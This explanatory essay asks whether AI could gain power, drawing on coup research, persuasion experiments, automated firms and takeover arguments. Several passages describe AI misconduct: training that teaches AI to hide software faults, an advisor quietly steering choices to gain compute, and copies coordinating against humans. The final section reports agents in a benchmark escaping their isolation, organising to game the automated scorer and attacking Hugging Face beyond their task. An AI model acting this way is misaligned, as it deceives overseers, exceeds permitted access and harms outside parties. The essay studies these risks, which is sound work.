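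An AI advisor could also gain control without any grand strategy. Suppose it recommends a supplier that is cheap and reliable, and that also gives the AI access to more computers. Its explanation is true and the managers can check it, but they don't learn why the AI preferred this supplier to an equally good one. After a hundred successful recommendations, they may stop checking.

Another reader of the essay pointed out that an AI would need only one strategy that beat humanity, whereas Barak and Edelman give general reasons why elaborate strategies tend to fail. A second objected that scientists and engineers also need long-term plans, since the design of a large program depends on early choices. If so, a really good AI engineer would have to learn some of the skills of an AI CEO.

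### When the AI holds the tools

AI has changed a great deal since both essays were published. In May 2026, Google reported that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system for about $900 in usage fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the report in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They pointed out that the "single prompt" behind the project was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. But they agreed that evidence was mounting that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

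Barak and Edelman's point about training therefore looks weaker than it did. They noted that games suit reinforcement learning because a program can return to an earlier position and try again. Software also allows this, since an agent can run a test, see that it fails and undo the last change. Nobody can restart a company or an election that way, so their point may still hold for the strategies that worry them most. An operating system is also a short-term product by their definition, however long it takes to build, because people can test it when it is finished. Completing long tasks like this does not by itself show that AI has become good at long-term strategy.

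Short-term training may also produce long-term goals by accident. Suppose a company rewards an AI for writing software that appears to work, and some versions of the AI learn to hide faults. A month later, customers find the faults and the company trains the AI not to repeat them. The AI may stop hiding faults, or it may learn to hide them for longer than a month. If the company keeps correcting only the faults it finds, it could end up favouring an AI that cares about distant consequences. Barak and Edelman concede that training on short tasks could do this, but they expect avoiding it to be easier than giving the right goals to an AI designed to think long-term. A company that is itself harmed by hidden faults also has a good reason to look for them.

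The larger change is that AI agents now use tools themselves. They send emails, write files and make purchases through their users' accounts, whereas both essays mostly imagine people using AI to do things. *Agency in the Age of AI* (Palfrey, 2026) describes OpenAI's acquisition of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, as a sign that companies are quickly giving agents more access, "from emails to bank accounts". Palfrey says the results have included deleted inboxes and outages at Amazon's cloud computing service.

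That is hard to reconcile with the expectation that AI systems would have to prove reliable first. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about consequential decisions, and a deleted inbox is a minor harm. But oliviahelens points out that the US armed forces already use AI widely, and that the Pentagon has asked the AI company Anthropic to let it use its most advanced model without restriction for "all lawful purposes".

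An AI can also influence a consequential decision without any tools if an official copies its answer. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects superintelligence soon, mentions news reports from April 2025 that AI might have set the US government's new tariff rates. Four popular chatbots recommended the same odd formula when people asked them how to calculate tariffs. The government denied using AI but didn't explain who had worked out the rates.

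A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online forum post, reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Agents that handle email and shopping come close, but much depends on how often they fail. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged. An assistant that books the right flight 19 times out of 20 is impressive, but some people will let it manage their savings unsupervised, which few should do.

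### Why people might give up control

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious users of AI, such as hospitals, when the most aggressive users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The guide replies that such figures can mislead. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before.

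Doctors can adopt AI quickly and still make the decisions themselves, and according to the guide, malpractice law, professional codes and regulation will probably keep them doing so. Other businesses have weaker reasons to keep humans in charge of decisions. Suppose two online shops use the same AI to set prices, but only one pays staff to approve every change. If the staff rarely find a mistake, the other shop saves money and reacts faster, which gives it a competitive advantage. oliviahelens sees the same incentive among AI developers. Even those who care about safety may tolerate errors in order to move faster, because many of them believe the safest outcome is for a careful company to reach superintelligence first. Human review is most likely to survive where a firm that drops it has to pay for the resulting mistakes.

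Keeping people formally in charge would not be enough to keep them in control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, someone may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, and an organisation may be able to switch off an AI but have no acceptable way of running essential services without it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control as the ability to set goals and achieve them, and argues that people can lose some of this ability to AI far below the level of superintelligence. On that definition, a hospital that cannot safely switch off its scheduling system has lost some control, even if the system is quite simple and has no plans of its own.

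### What the human adds

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is meaningfully more intelligent than people who use AI. oliviahelens objects that their claim is true almost by construction, because any improvement in the AI also improves the team of human and AI. She adds that AI systems already use tools and will be able to use other AI systems too. The fairer comparison is between the team and the same AI with the same tools but no human.

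Chess is a difficult precedent for this view. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted tournaments in which people teamed up with programs, and for years these teams beat programs playing alone. By about 2013, according to oliviahelens, the human no longer contributed anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human chess player can now do little better than defer to the program, but Narayanan says that "most tasks aren't like chess". Unlike chess players, who are limited by how much they can calculate, medical researchers are limited by what nobody yet knows.

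This is a good reason to think that an AI working alone would gain less in medicine than in chess, but it doesn't show that a human partner would contribute anything. If an AI does just as well alone, the human partner remains only because a law, a bank or a board of directors requires one. People's power then comes from their authority and no longer from their skill with tools.

The AI Futures Project accepts that auditing and monitoring will help while AI systems are close to human ability, but expects these safeguards to fail against much more capable systems. It compares them to a good password, which stops ordinary criminals but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Because spy agencies face such opponents, they also vet their own staff carefully for loyalty. The comparison is reasonable, but even Mossad relies on people, money and the backing of a state. An AI under strict controls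 would first have to obtain such resources, and the controls exist partly to prevent that.

The guide acknowledges that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan's latest defence of the thesis deals with misuse. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees with them that AI's effects on jobs have been slow but thinks its dangers are abnormal and may justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that controlling the spread of AI would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. They would rather strengthen society's defences in many places than depend on a single barrier.

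In the same reply, they say that their arguments about jobs and misuse rest on different grounds. New technology changes employment slowly because organisations take time to adopt it, but an attacker can use it straight away. An AI that had stolen its access could also act without waiting for a company to reorganise or a regulator to approve it, so slow adoption would protect people only while their security held.

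## Power as authority and other people's cooperation

An AI that broke into a government's computers could send orders in the president's name, but the orders would achieve nothing unless soldiers and officials carried them out. Patel thinks people become powerful mainly because they have the authority and trust to get many others to work with them, and that brilliant scheming matters much less. Trump can send troops abroad because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives its president the right to command the troops. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people about power because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning.

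Research on coups and revolutions suggests that people keep obeying a ruler, even one many of them dislike, largely because they expect everyone else to. Patel doesn't explain why people obey, but the reason determines how hard it would be for a newcomer, such as an AI, to win their obedience.

### How a coup succeeds

During a coup, soldiers receive orders from two sides and have to decide whose authority to accept. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power*, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Much of the book is about Ghana, which had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983.

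Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Officers mostly want to be on the winning side, both to survive and to avoid killing their fellow soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that they can't easily tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing wrongly is very dangerous. Other common theories treat a coup as a battle, won by the side that captures the key targets, or as an election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer.

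Suppose an officer prefers the government. Siding with it is worth 10 to him if it wins, siding with the plotters is worth 5 if they win, and being on the losing side is worth nothing. He does better by joining the plotters once he thinks their chance of success is above two thirds. An officer with the opposite preferences does better by staying loyal as long as he thinks their chance is below one third. Officers' expectations about who will win can therefore matter more than their preferences.

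Coup plotters mainly need to convince soldiers that the coup has already succeeded. Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI-enabled coups at the research institute Forethought, describes how they do this in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). They seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them and the old government has fallen. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement becomes more believable. It can work even on a soldier who doubts it, as long as he expects other soldiers to believe it. Plotters can get the same effect by gathering the generals, telling them everyone present supports the coup, and waiting for someone to object.

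By 1978, nearly all of Ghana's senior officers wanted to remove President Acheampong, but they could not meet without him because that would have looked suspicious. Then Acheampong sent one general a letter criticising the command structure. The general used it as an excuse to hold a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup. Jerry Rawlings, a low-ranking officer, later took power with fewer than a dozen armed men. The government had helped him by broadcasting warnings about him and pleas not to cooperate, which made the government look weak.

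The 1991 Soviet coup, by contrast, collapsed within days, even though the plotters included most of the country's senior leaders and had overwhelming military force. They let Boris Yeltsin reach the Russian parliament, where he made defiant speeches while his allies spread rumours that the coup was failing.

These cases fit Singh's theory well, but they don't rule out the other two. If the Soviet plotters had arrested Yeltsin on the first morning, as good tacticians would have, he could not have made any speeches. Singh also finds that success correlates strongly with the ability to appear in control, but plotters who appear to be in control often do have control.

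### Hidden preferences and thresholds

Civilians face a similar choice when they decide whether to oppose a government openly. Kuran (1989) argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. A government that seems unshakeable can therefore lose its support after a trivial event makes the opposition look slightly larger. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised everyone, including the people who took part. They had hidden their opinions, which gave governments they despised "an aura of invincibility".

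People in democracies can misjudge one another's opinions too. Kuran's later book *Private Truths, Public Lies* cites a study from the 1970s in which 18 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 47 per cent believed that most white Americans did.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on a single person. He imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

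If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends there. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Granovetter expresses the process as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. Here r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. He also considers crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The formula gives a riot of about four people if the standard deviation (how widely the thresholds vary) is 12, but everyone joins if it is 13.

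Real crowds may be less sensitive than this to small changes in the group. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduces that sensitivity. For example, if someone with a threshold of 2 sometimes joins after seeing just one rioter, the riot can spread even when nobody has a threshold of 1.

The same model can describe obedience. One official might refuse an illegal order on her own, while another would refuse only after ten colleagues had. Whether the order succeeds depends on how these thresholds are distributed, and the ability of the person who gave it may make no difference. In Granovetter's example, the person who breaks the window is equally clever and brave in both crowds.

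Ability could still help someone who knew the thresholds. In the second crowd, that person would only need to persuade one of the two people with a threshold of 2 to join slightly sooner. Kuran's work suggests that nobody knows the thresholds, because people hide what they think. But an AI that talked privately with millions of people might learn more about their real opinions than any secret police force has, though it would still need a way to act on what it learned.

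### How an AI could gain authority

The simplest way for an AI to gain authority is for an organisation to delegate some to it. A tax office could let an AI decide whom to audit, and taxpayers would comply as they do now. The authority would still belong to the office, which could take it back as long as it had another way to choose whom to audit.

People may become less inclined to take back authority they have given an AI as they get used to it and come to trust it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave American voters a new chatbot and paid them to use it. Over the first four weeks, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. That is a small change, and trusting a chatbot's answers is different from accepting its right to give orders. Drivers, for example, usually follow a satnav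 because they trust its directions, but they don't feel obliged to obey it.

An AI could also act through a human leader. When a minister adopts an AI's recommendation, it becomes an instruction that civil servants have a duty to follow, and they may never learn where it came from. The AI needs only the minister's trust, because the civil servants already obey the minister. This is probably the easiest way for an AI to gain influence over a state, but the influence lasts only while the minister stays in office and keeps taking its advice.

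Finally, an AI could try to persuade people directly. Researchers have tested this in large experiments, which give some idea of how easily an AI might win over a minister.

### How persuasive AI is

AI beat some of the best human persuaders researchers could recruit in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included top performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The best persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

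| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI normally wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37. Across the experiments, more claims went with more persuasion, and false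 claims worked about as well as true ones.

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information, which is closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to a deeper understanding of people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models are only slightly more persuasive, based on tests of 19 models with 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Ten times as much training computation predicted only about 1.6 points more persuasion. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of their later training. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than a point.

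In the same experiments, a small, cheap open model matched the persuasiveness of the older version of GPT-4o. The researchers had the small model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. However, techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

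Newer models have nevertheless done better than older ones against conventional campaigning. In a 2025 experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots with a real video advertisement about college tuition for illegal immigrants (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). The chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points and the advertisement by 13.5. Earlier research in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because a typical conversation lasted seven turns and the video lasted at most a minute.

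A change of opinion has little effect on who holds power unless people act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. These are the people who matter in Kuran's account, because they privately agree but haven't yet acted. However, signing a petition is much safer than defying an army.

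AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the contest with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years collecting for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An AI would have to keep talking to people to keep them persuaded, and outside an experiment they may not want to discuss politics with it.

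Velez and colleagues tested this by secretly instructing their chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They told it to raise the subject only when it fit naturally, for instance in a conversation about jobs. Of the 3,160 people in the study, some got this chatbot for eight weeks, while others got an ordinary one. At the end, some of those with the ordinary chatbot also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

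Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum, these would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. About 40 per cent of people using the persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even though the researchers had added features to steer conversations towards the economy. Those who did see it changed their minds only a little. Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

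A company could instruct its chatbot to push harder than this one did, but more people would notice. An AI trying to win over a whole country would therefore depend on whoever controls its access to the public, and on the public's patience. The experiments are less informative about winning over a few people in important positions. A general has much more to lose than a survey participant, but an AI might also spend months trying to persuade him. The researchers also didn't measure soldiers' expectations of one another, which Singh's plotters try to change. A convincing fake broadcast might change those expectations without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

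### When rulers need fewer people

If power depends on cooperation, people can limit it by refusing to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this limit. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group may no longer need many people's consent to seize and keep power.

On AXRP, Davidson gives another example from Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. It needed other people to keep the country running, and they had stopped cooperating. Davidson says that such a government might be able to replace them with sufficiently powerful AI.

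He is also worried about executive coups, in which a leader who already holds office removes the checks on it one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Such leaders currently need many supporters, so they have to justify their actions in terms those supporters can accept. AI officials might follow instructions without any justification. A leader who denied opponents access to equally good AI would also have better strategic advice than they did. Superior cognition could therefore help in an executive coup, but the person using it would already have authority.

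The change would be greatest in the armed forces. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, which makes it very hard for a president to use them in a coup. Davidson points out that current law might allow the military to program robot soldiers to obey only the president.

A coup might not need a fully automated army. In Granovetter's second crowd, the riot stopped at one person because nobody had a threshold of 1. If that person had brought a single machine that always followed orders, there would have been two rioters, and everyone else would have joined in turn. Davidson similarly thinks it would be enough if 10 per cent of AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

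But machines could also make a coup harder. Soldiers change sides when they think the other side is winning, whereas a robot that refused illegal orders from anyone would keep refusing even if the coup seemed to be succeeding. Much therefore depends on who writes the instructions for military and government AI, and on whether anyone else can inspect them.

Replacing people completely is also harder than replacing soldiers and clerks. Robots need spare parts, electricity and new chips, and the people who supply these could refuse until machines did that work too. A ruler could probably hold out for a while on existing stocks. Over a longer period, replacing people with machines could weaken their bargaining power even without a coup.

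Patel's account describes people doing most of the work of government, and Davidson's argument applies once they no longer do. Authority would still matter at the start, because the plotters would need to get control of the AI, most likely through a public office or an AI company. Afterwards they would depend on the AI as earlier rulers depended on their generals. And because they would have replaced the people who might have refused orders, they would have few people left to check whether the AI was still obeying them.

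## Power from numbers, copying and automated firms

Machines that could replace a ruler's soldiers and officials could also replace a company's staff, from the call centre to the chief executive. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and thinks this is a better picture of the future than one AI outthinking everybody. No single AI in such a firm would have to be much cleverer than a capable person. The firm's power would depend on how many AIs it had and how well they worked together.

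### What copies can do that people cannot

Because every instance of a model runs on the same weights, a company pays for the training once and can spread the cost over any number of copies. Patel's earlier essay *What fully automated firms will look like* suggests that it could therefore make sense to give a model the equivalent of a PhD in every relevant field and decades of business case studies, an expense nobody could justify for one human employee.

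Instances can also share what they learn on the job. If one spends an hour reading a company's accounts, an engineer can copy its context into a hundred new instances, because the context is only data. Each then continues as if it had read the accounts itself.

Combining what the instances learn is harder. If the hundred instances spend a week on different branches of the business, their combined contexts may be far too long for any one of them to hold. They can write summaries for one another, which lose detail, or the company can train the model further on what they found. Patel imagines future AIs exchanging the numbers inside their networks instead of words, with almost no misunderstanding.

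More hardware allows more copies of an AI to run at once. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith calls this AI's most obvious advantage. The supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, but a country can build more data centres by reinvesting part of what it produces, as it does with factories. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. He expects large gains from it even if AI never beats people in a test of intelligence.

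### Automated firms

Patel's main example is Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The real Pichai relies on filtered reports and key meetings because he cannot follow 200,000 employees and hundreds of products himself. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything the copies saw. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for mega-Sundar, since a single good decision might be worth billions.

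An automated firm could copy whatever worked. Patel borrows a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporation of fifty years ago has not cloned itself and taken over every market. Branwen answers that corporations are made up of people, who are not interchangeable. An automated firm, by contrast, could duplicate its best team and set the copies to work on a thousand projects.

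Firms would probably also grow larger. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because it is cheaper to keep staff than to negotiate a new contract for every task, so anything that makes internal coordination cheaper favours bigger companies. Patel still doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy. A firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses are a slow but unbiased test of whether they have. If every manager is a copy of the same AI, they may all misjudge a market in the same way, while competitors run by other AIs may get it right.

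Copying gives a firm less of an advantage if its competitors can rent the same model. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI will undercut one that doesn't, but once every insurer has done so, most of the benefit may go to customers or to the company that owns the model. Patel expects firms to compete through private data and industry knowledge instead. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect automated firms to beat firms staffed by people than to expect any particular automated firm to win.

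People could still own these firms and receive their profits. Patel emphasizes that the AI chief executive would know everything about the business, while its shareholders would still know almost nothing. The shareholders would have the legal right to give orders but would struggle to judge the results.

He is only 25 per cent sure that his description is roughly right, and it may also be a long way off. In the fictional history *Looking back from 2041*, the first fully automated corporations appear in 2032 as unsuccessful gimmicks overseen by human boards. Automated management spreads over the following years, and many firms keep human workers for physical tasks until cheap robots arrive. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic expects some institutions to become agent-only wherever agents are faster or cheaper.

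### The argument from numbers

Automated firms would win by trading with people. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead considers what would happen if a large population of AIs fought humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that each AI can do what a person working remotely could do, but is not fundamentally smarter than people.

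The argument relies on training a model taking far more computing power than running it. If one copy working at human speed needs 10^14 operations a second, it uses about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year. If training took 10^30 operations, the computers that trained the model could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies for an AI developed around 2036, which is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

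The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If training takes a ten-thousandth as much computing power but each copy needs as much as before, the number of copies falls to 30,000. However, the AIs could then earn money and rent more hardware, so Karnofsky treats his figure as a starting point.

People could respond by switching off the servers, but Karnofsky thinks the AIs could persuade or pay human allies to rent property for them, or could appear to be working for a company while using its computers for their own purposes. He also considers the objection that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would balance one another, and replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs were willing to cooperate against people.

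Karnofsky assumes that willingness. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", AIs consistently coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reason for later posts. Even willing AIs would have to agree on a plan and when to act, and keep both secret from people reading their messages. Unless they could do this, hundreds of millions of AI workers could not act as a single force.

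On the other hand, copies might move together more suddenly than people do. In Granovetter's model of a riot, described earlier, people have widely varying thresholds for joining, so a few visibly riot before the rest. If the crowd were identical copies, each willing to join once five others had, nothing would happen until five started, and then all the others would join at once, with very little visible build-up.

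Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the argument its best-known image, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* defines this country as millions of instances of one model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The instances absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can work separately or together. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such geniuses appeared around 2027, and answers that the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

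Amodei's country has quality and speed as well as numbers, so it is a poor test of what numbers alone would achieve. He also worries about more outcomes than Karnofsky does. The country might have hostile goals of its own, obey a dictator or a company, or trade peacefully but put most people out of work.

### General intelligence spread across many agents

Amodei and Karnofsky imagine copies of a very capable model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers a group whose members are all much less capable. It suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that pass work to one another.

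In one example, a user wants a financial analysis that no agent in the network can produce alone. One agent takes charge and asks a second to find company filings and market news. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results. An agent that lacks a skill can look for another agent that has it, or buy that agent's services.

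Tomašev and colleagues also argue that a single top model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper specialists and pay for software that sends each task to the right one. Their other reason for expecting a patchwork of agents is that individual agents are very good at some tasks and very bad at others. That reason has weakened as single agents have improved. The cost argument still holds, because even a model that can do everything may cost more than a small one built for a single task, such as reading invoices.

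A developer can test a single model before release, but a patchwork AGI might have no obvious date of arrival. To detect one, Tomašev and colleagues would watch for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across many fields, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. They would still count a group that includes people as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired human experts only for narrow tasks.

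*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, from the research group Epoch AI, argues that a group gains a lot only on tasks that divide into parts needing little shared context. Translating a hundred manuals is such a task, while writing one novel probably isn't. Epoch AI believes most economically relevant tasks can be divided this way, but acknowledges that nobody has settled the question.

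Agents have not always cooperated well. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes a test in which Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions and a forum, and had them look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. According to the notes, agents readily start their own helpers but do not treat other agents as peers with separate goals, and they lack a clear hierarchy.

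### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand minds

A thousand copies of a model can do a thousand jobs at once, but asking them all the same question is much less useful. If the model misreads a clause in a contract, most of its copies will probably misread it too, so a vote among them will not reveal the mistake.

Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose N copies each estimate some quantity. Each copy's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of all N estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. If the copies were independent, an average over n of them would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent minds that would judge equally well:

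n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 1,000 copies correlate at 0.5, the copies together judge about as well as two independent minds, because 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5) is almost exactly 2. Adding more copies barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent minds can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here.

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies count as | 1,000 copies count as | Limit for any number of copies |
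|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Copies can still divide labour. A thousand copies can check a thousand contracts in the time one takes to check a single contract, though they may all miss the same kind of fault. The gain is smaller if some parts of a job have to wait for others. The same formula covers this case if ρ stands for the share of the job that can't be split up. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If half of a project has to happen in sequence, a thousand copies finish it only about twice as fast as one.

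Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the correlation for real copies. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and grouped the answers into teams of up to 30 copies of one model. The copies' random errors were unrelated and cancelled out. But all the copies shared most of the error on each question, so their errors correlated at about 0.906 across questions. By the formula, 30 copies count as about 1.1 independent ones.

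A team of 30 copies had an error only 1.7 per cent smaller than a single copy's. If the copies had been unbiased and independent on each question, the error would have fallen by at least 74 per cent. Three rounds of debate removed 93 per cent of the disagreement within teams but left the shared error almost unchanged.

These were small models, most of them far below the best. Larger ones will get more of the questions right, but their remaining mistakes may not be more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models' errors are more closely correlated.

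Mixing models from several companies improves accuracy less than it would if the models' errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge, among other things, whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

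Correlated errors do less damage when someone can check the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent on legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so a good enough checker could find correct answers that a vote would miss. Groups of AIs should therefore do best where success is easy to recognise, such as writing a program that has to run or opening a lock, and worst where it is hard to recognise, such as judging whether a foreign government is bluffing.

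### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents tried to organise itself. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for each other. Hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

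Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", so several of their figures are estimates.

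The trouble began with flaws in the benchmark, which had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks. One of these agents started a message board on 8 July. More than 50 others joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July. They wanted a general way to make the automated scorer pass them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, hoping to find clues there about how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but wanted to help their peers.

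The group had a rough organisation. One agent became the main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little chance of passing and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but would give the "collective" useful information. Agents also adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting one another's work, though this sometimes failed and led to conflict.

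Some of these experiments required an agent to end its own run while others remained to read the results, so no lone agent could have done them. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. However, the group did not find the general cheat it was looking for in the period they studied, and they could not tell how much of the coordination was useful.

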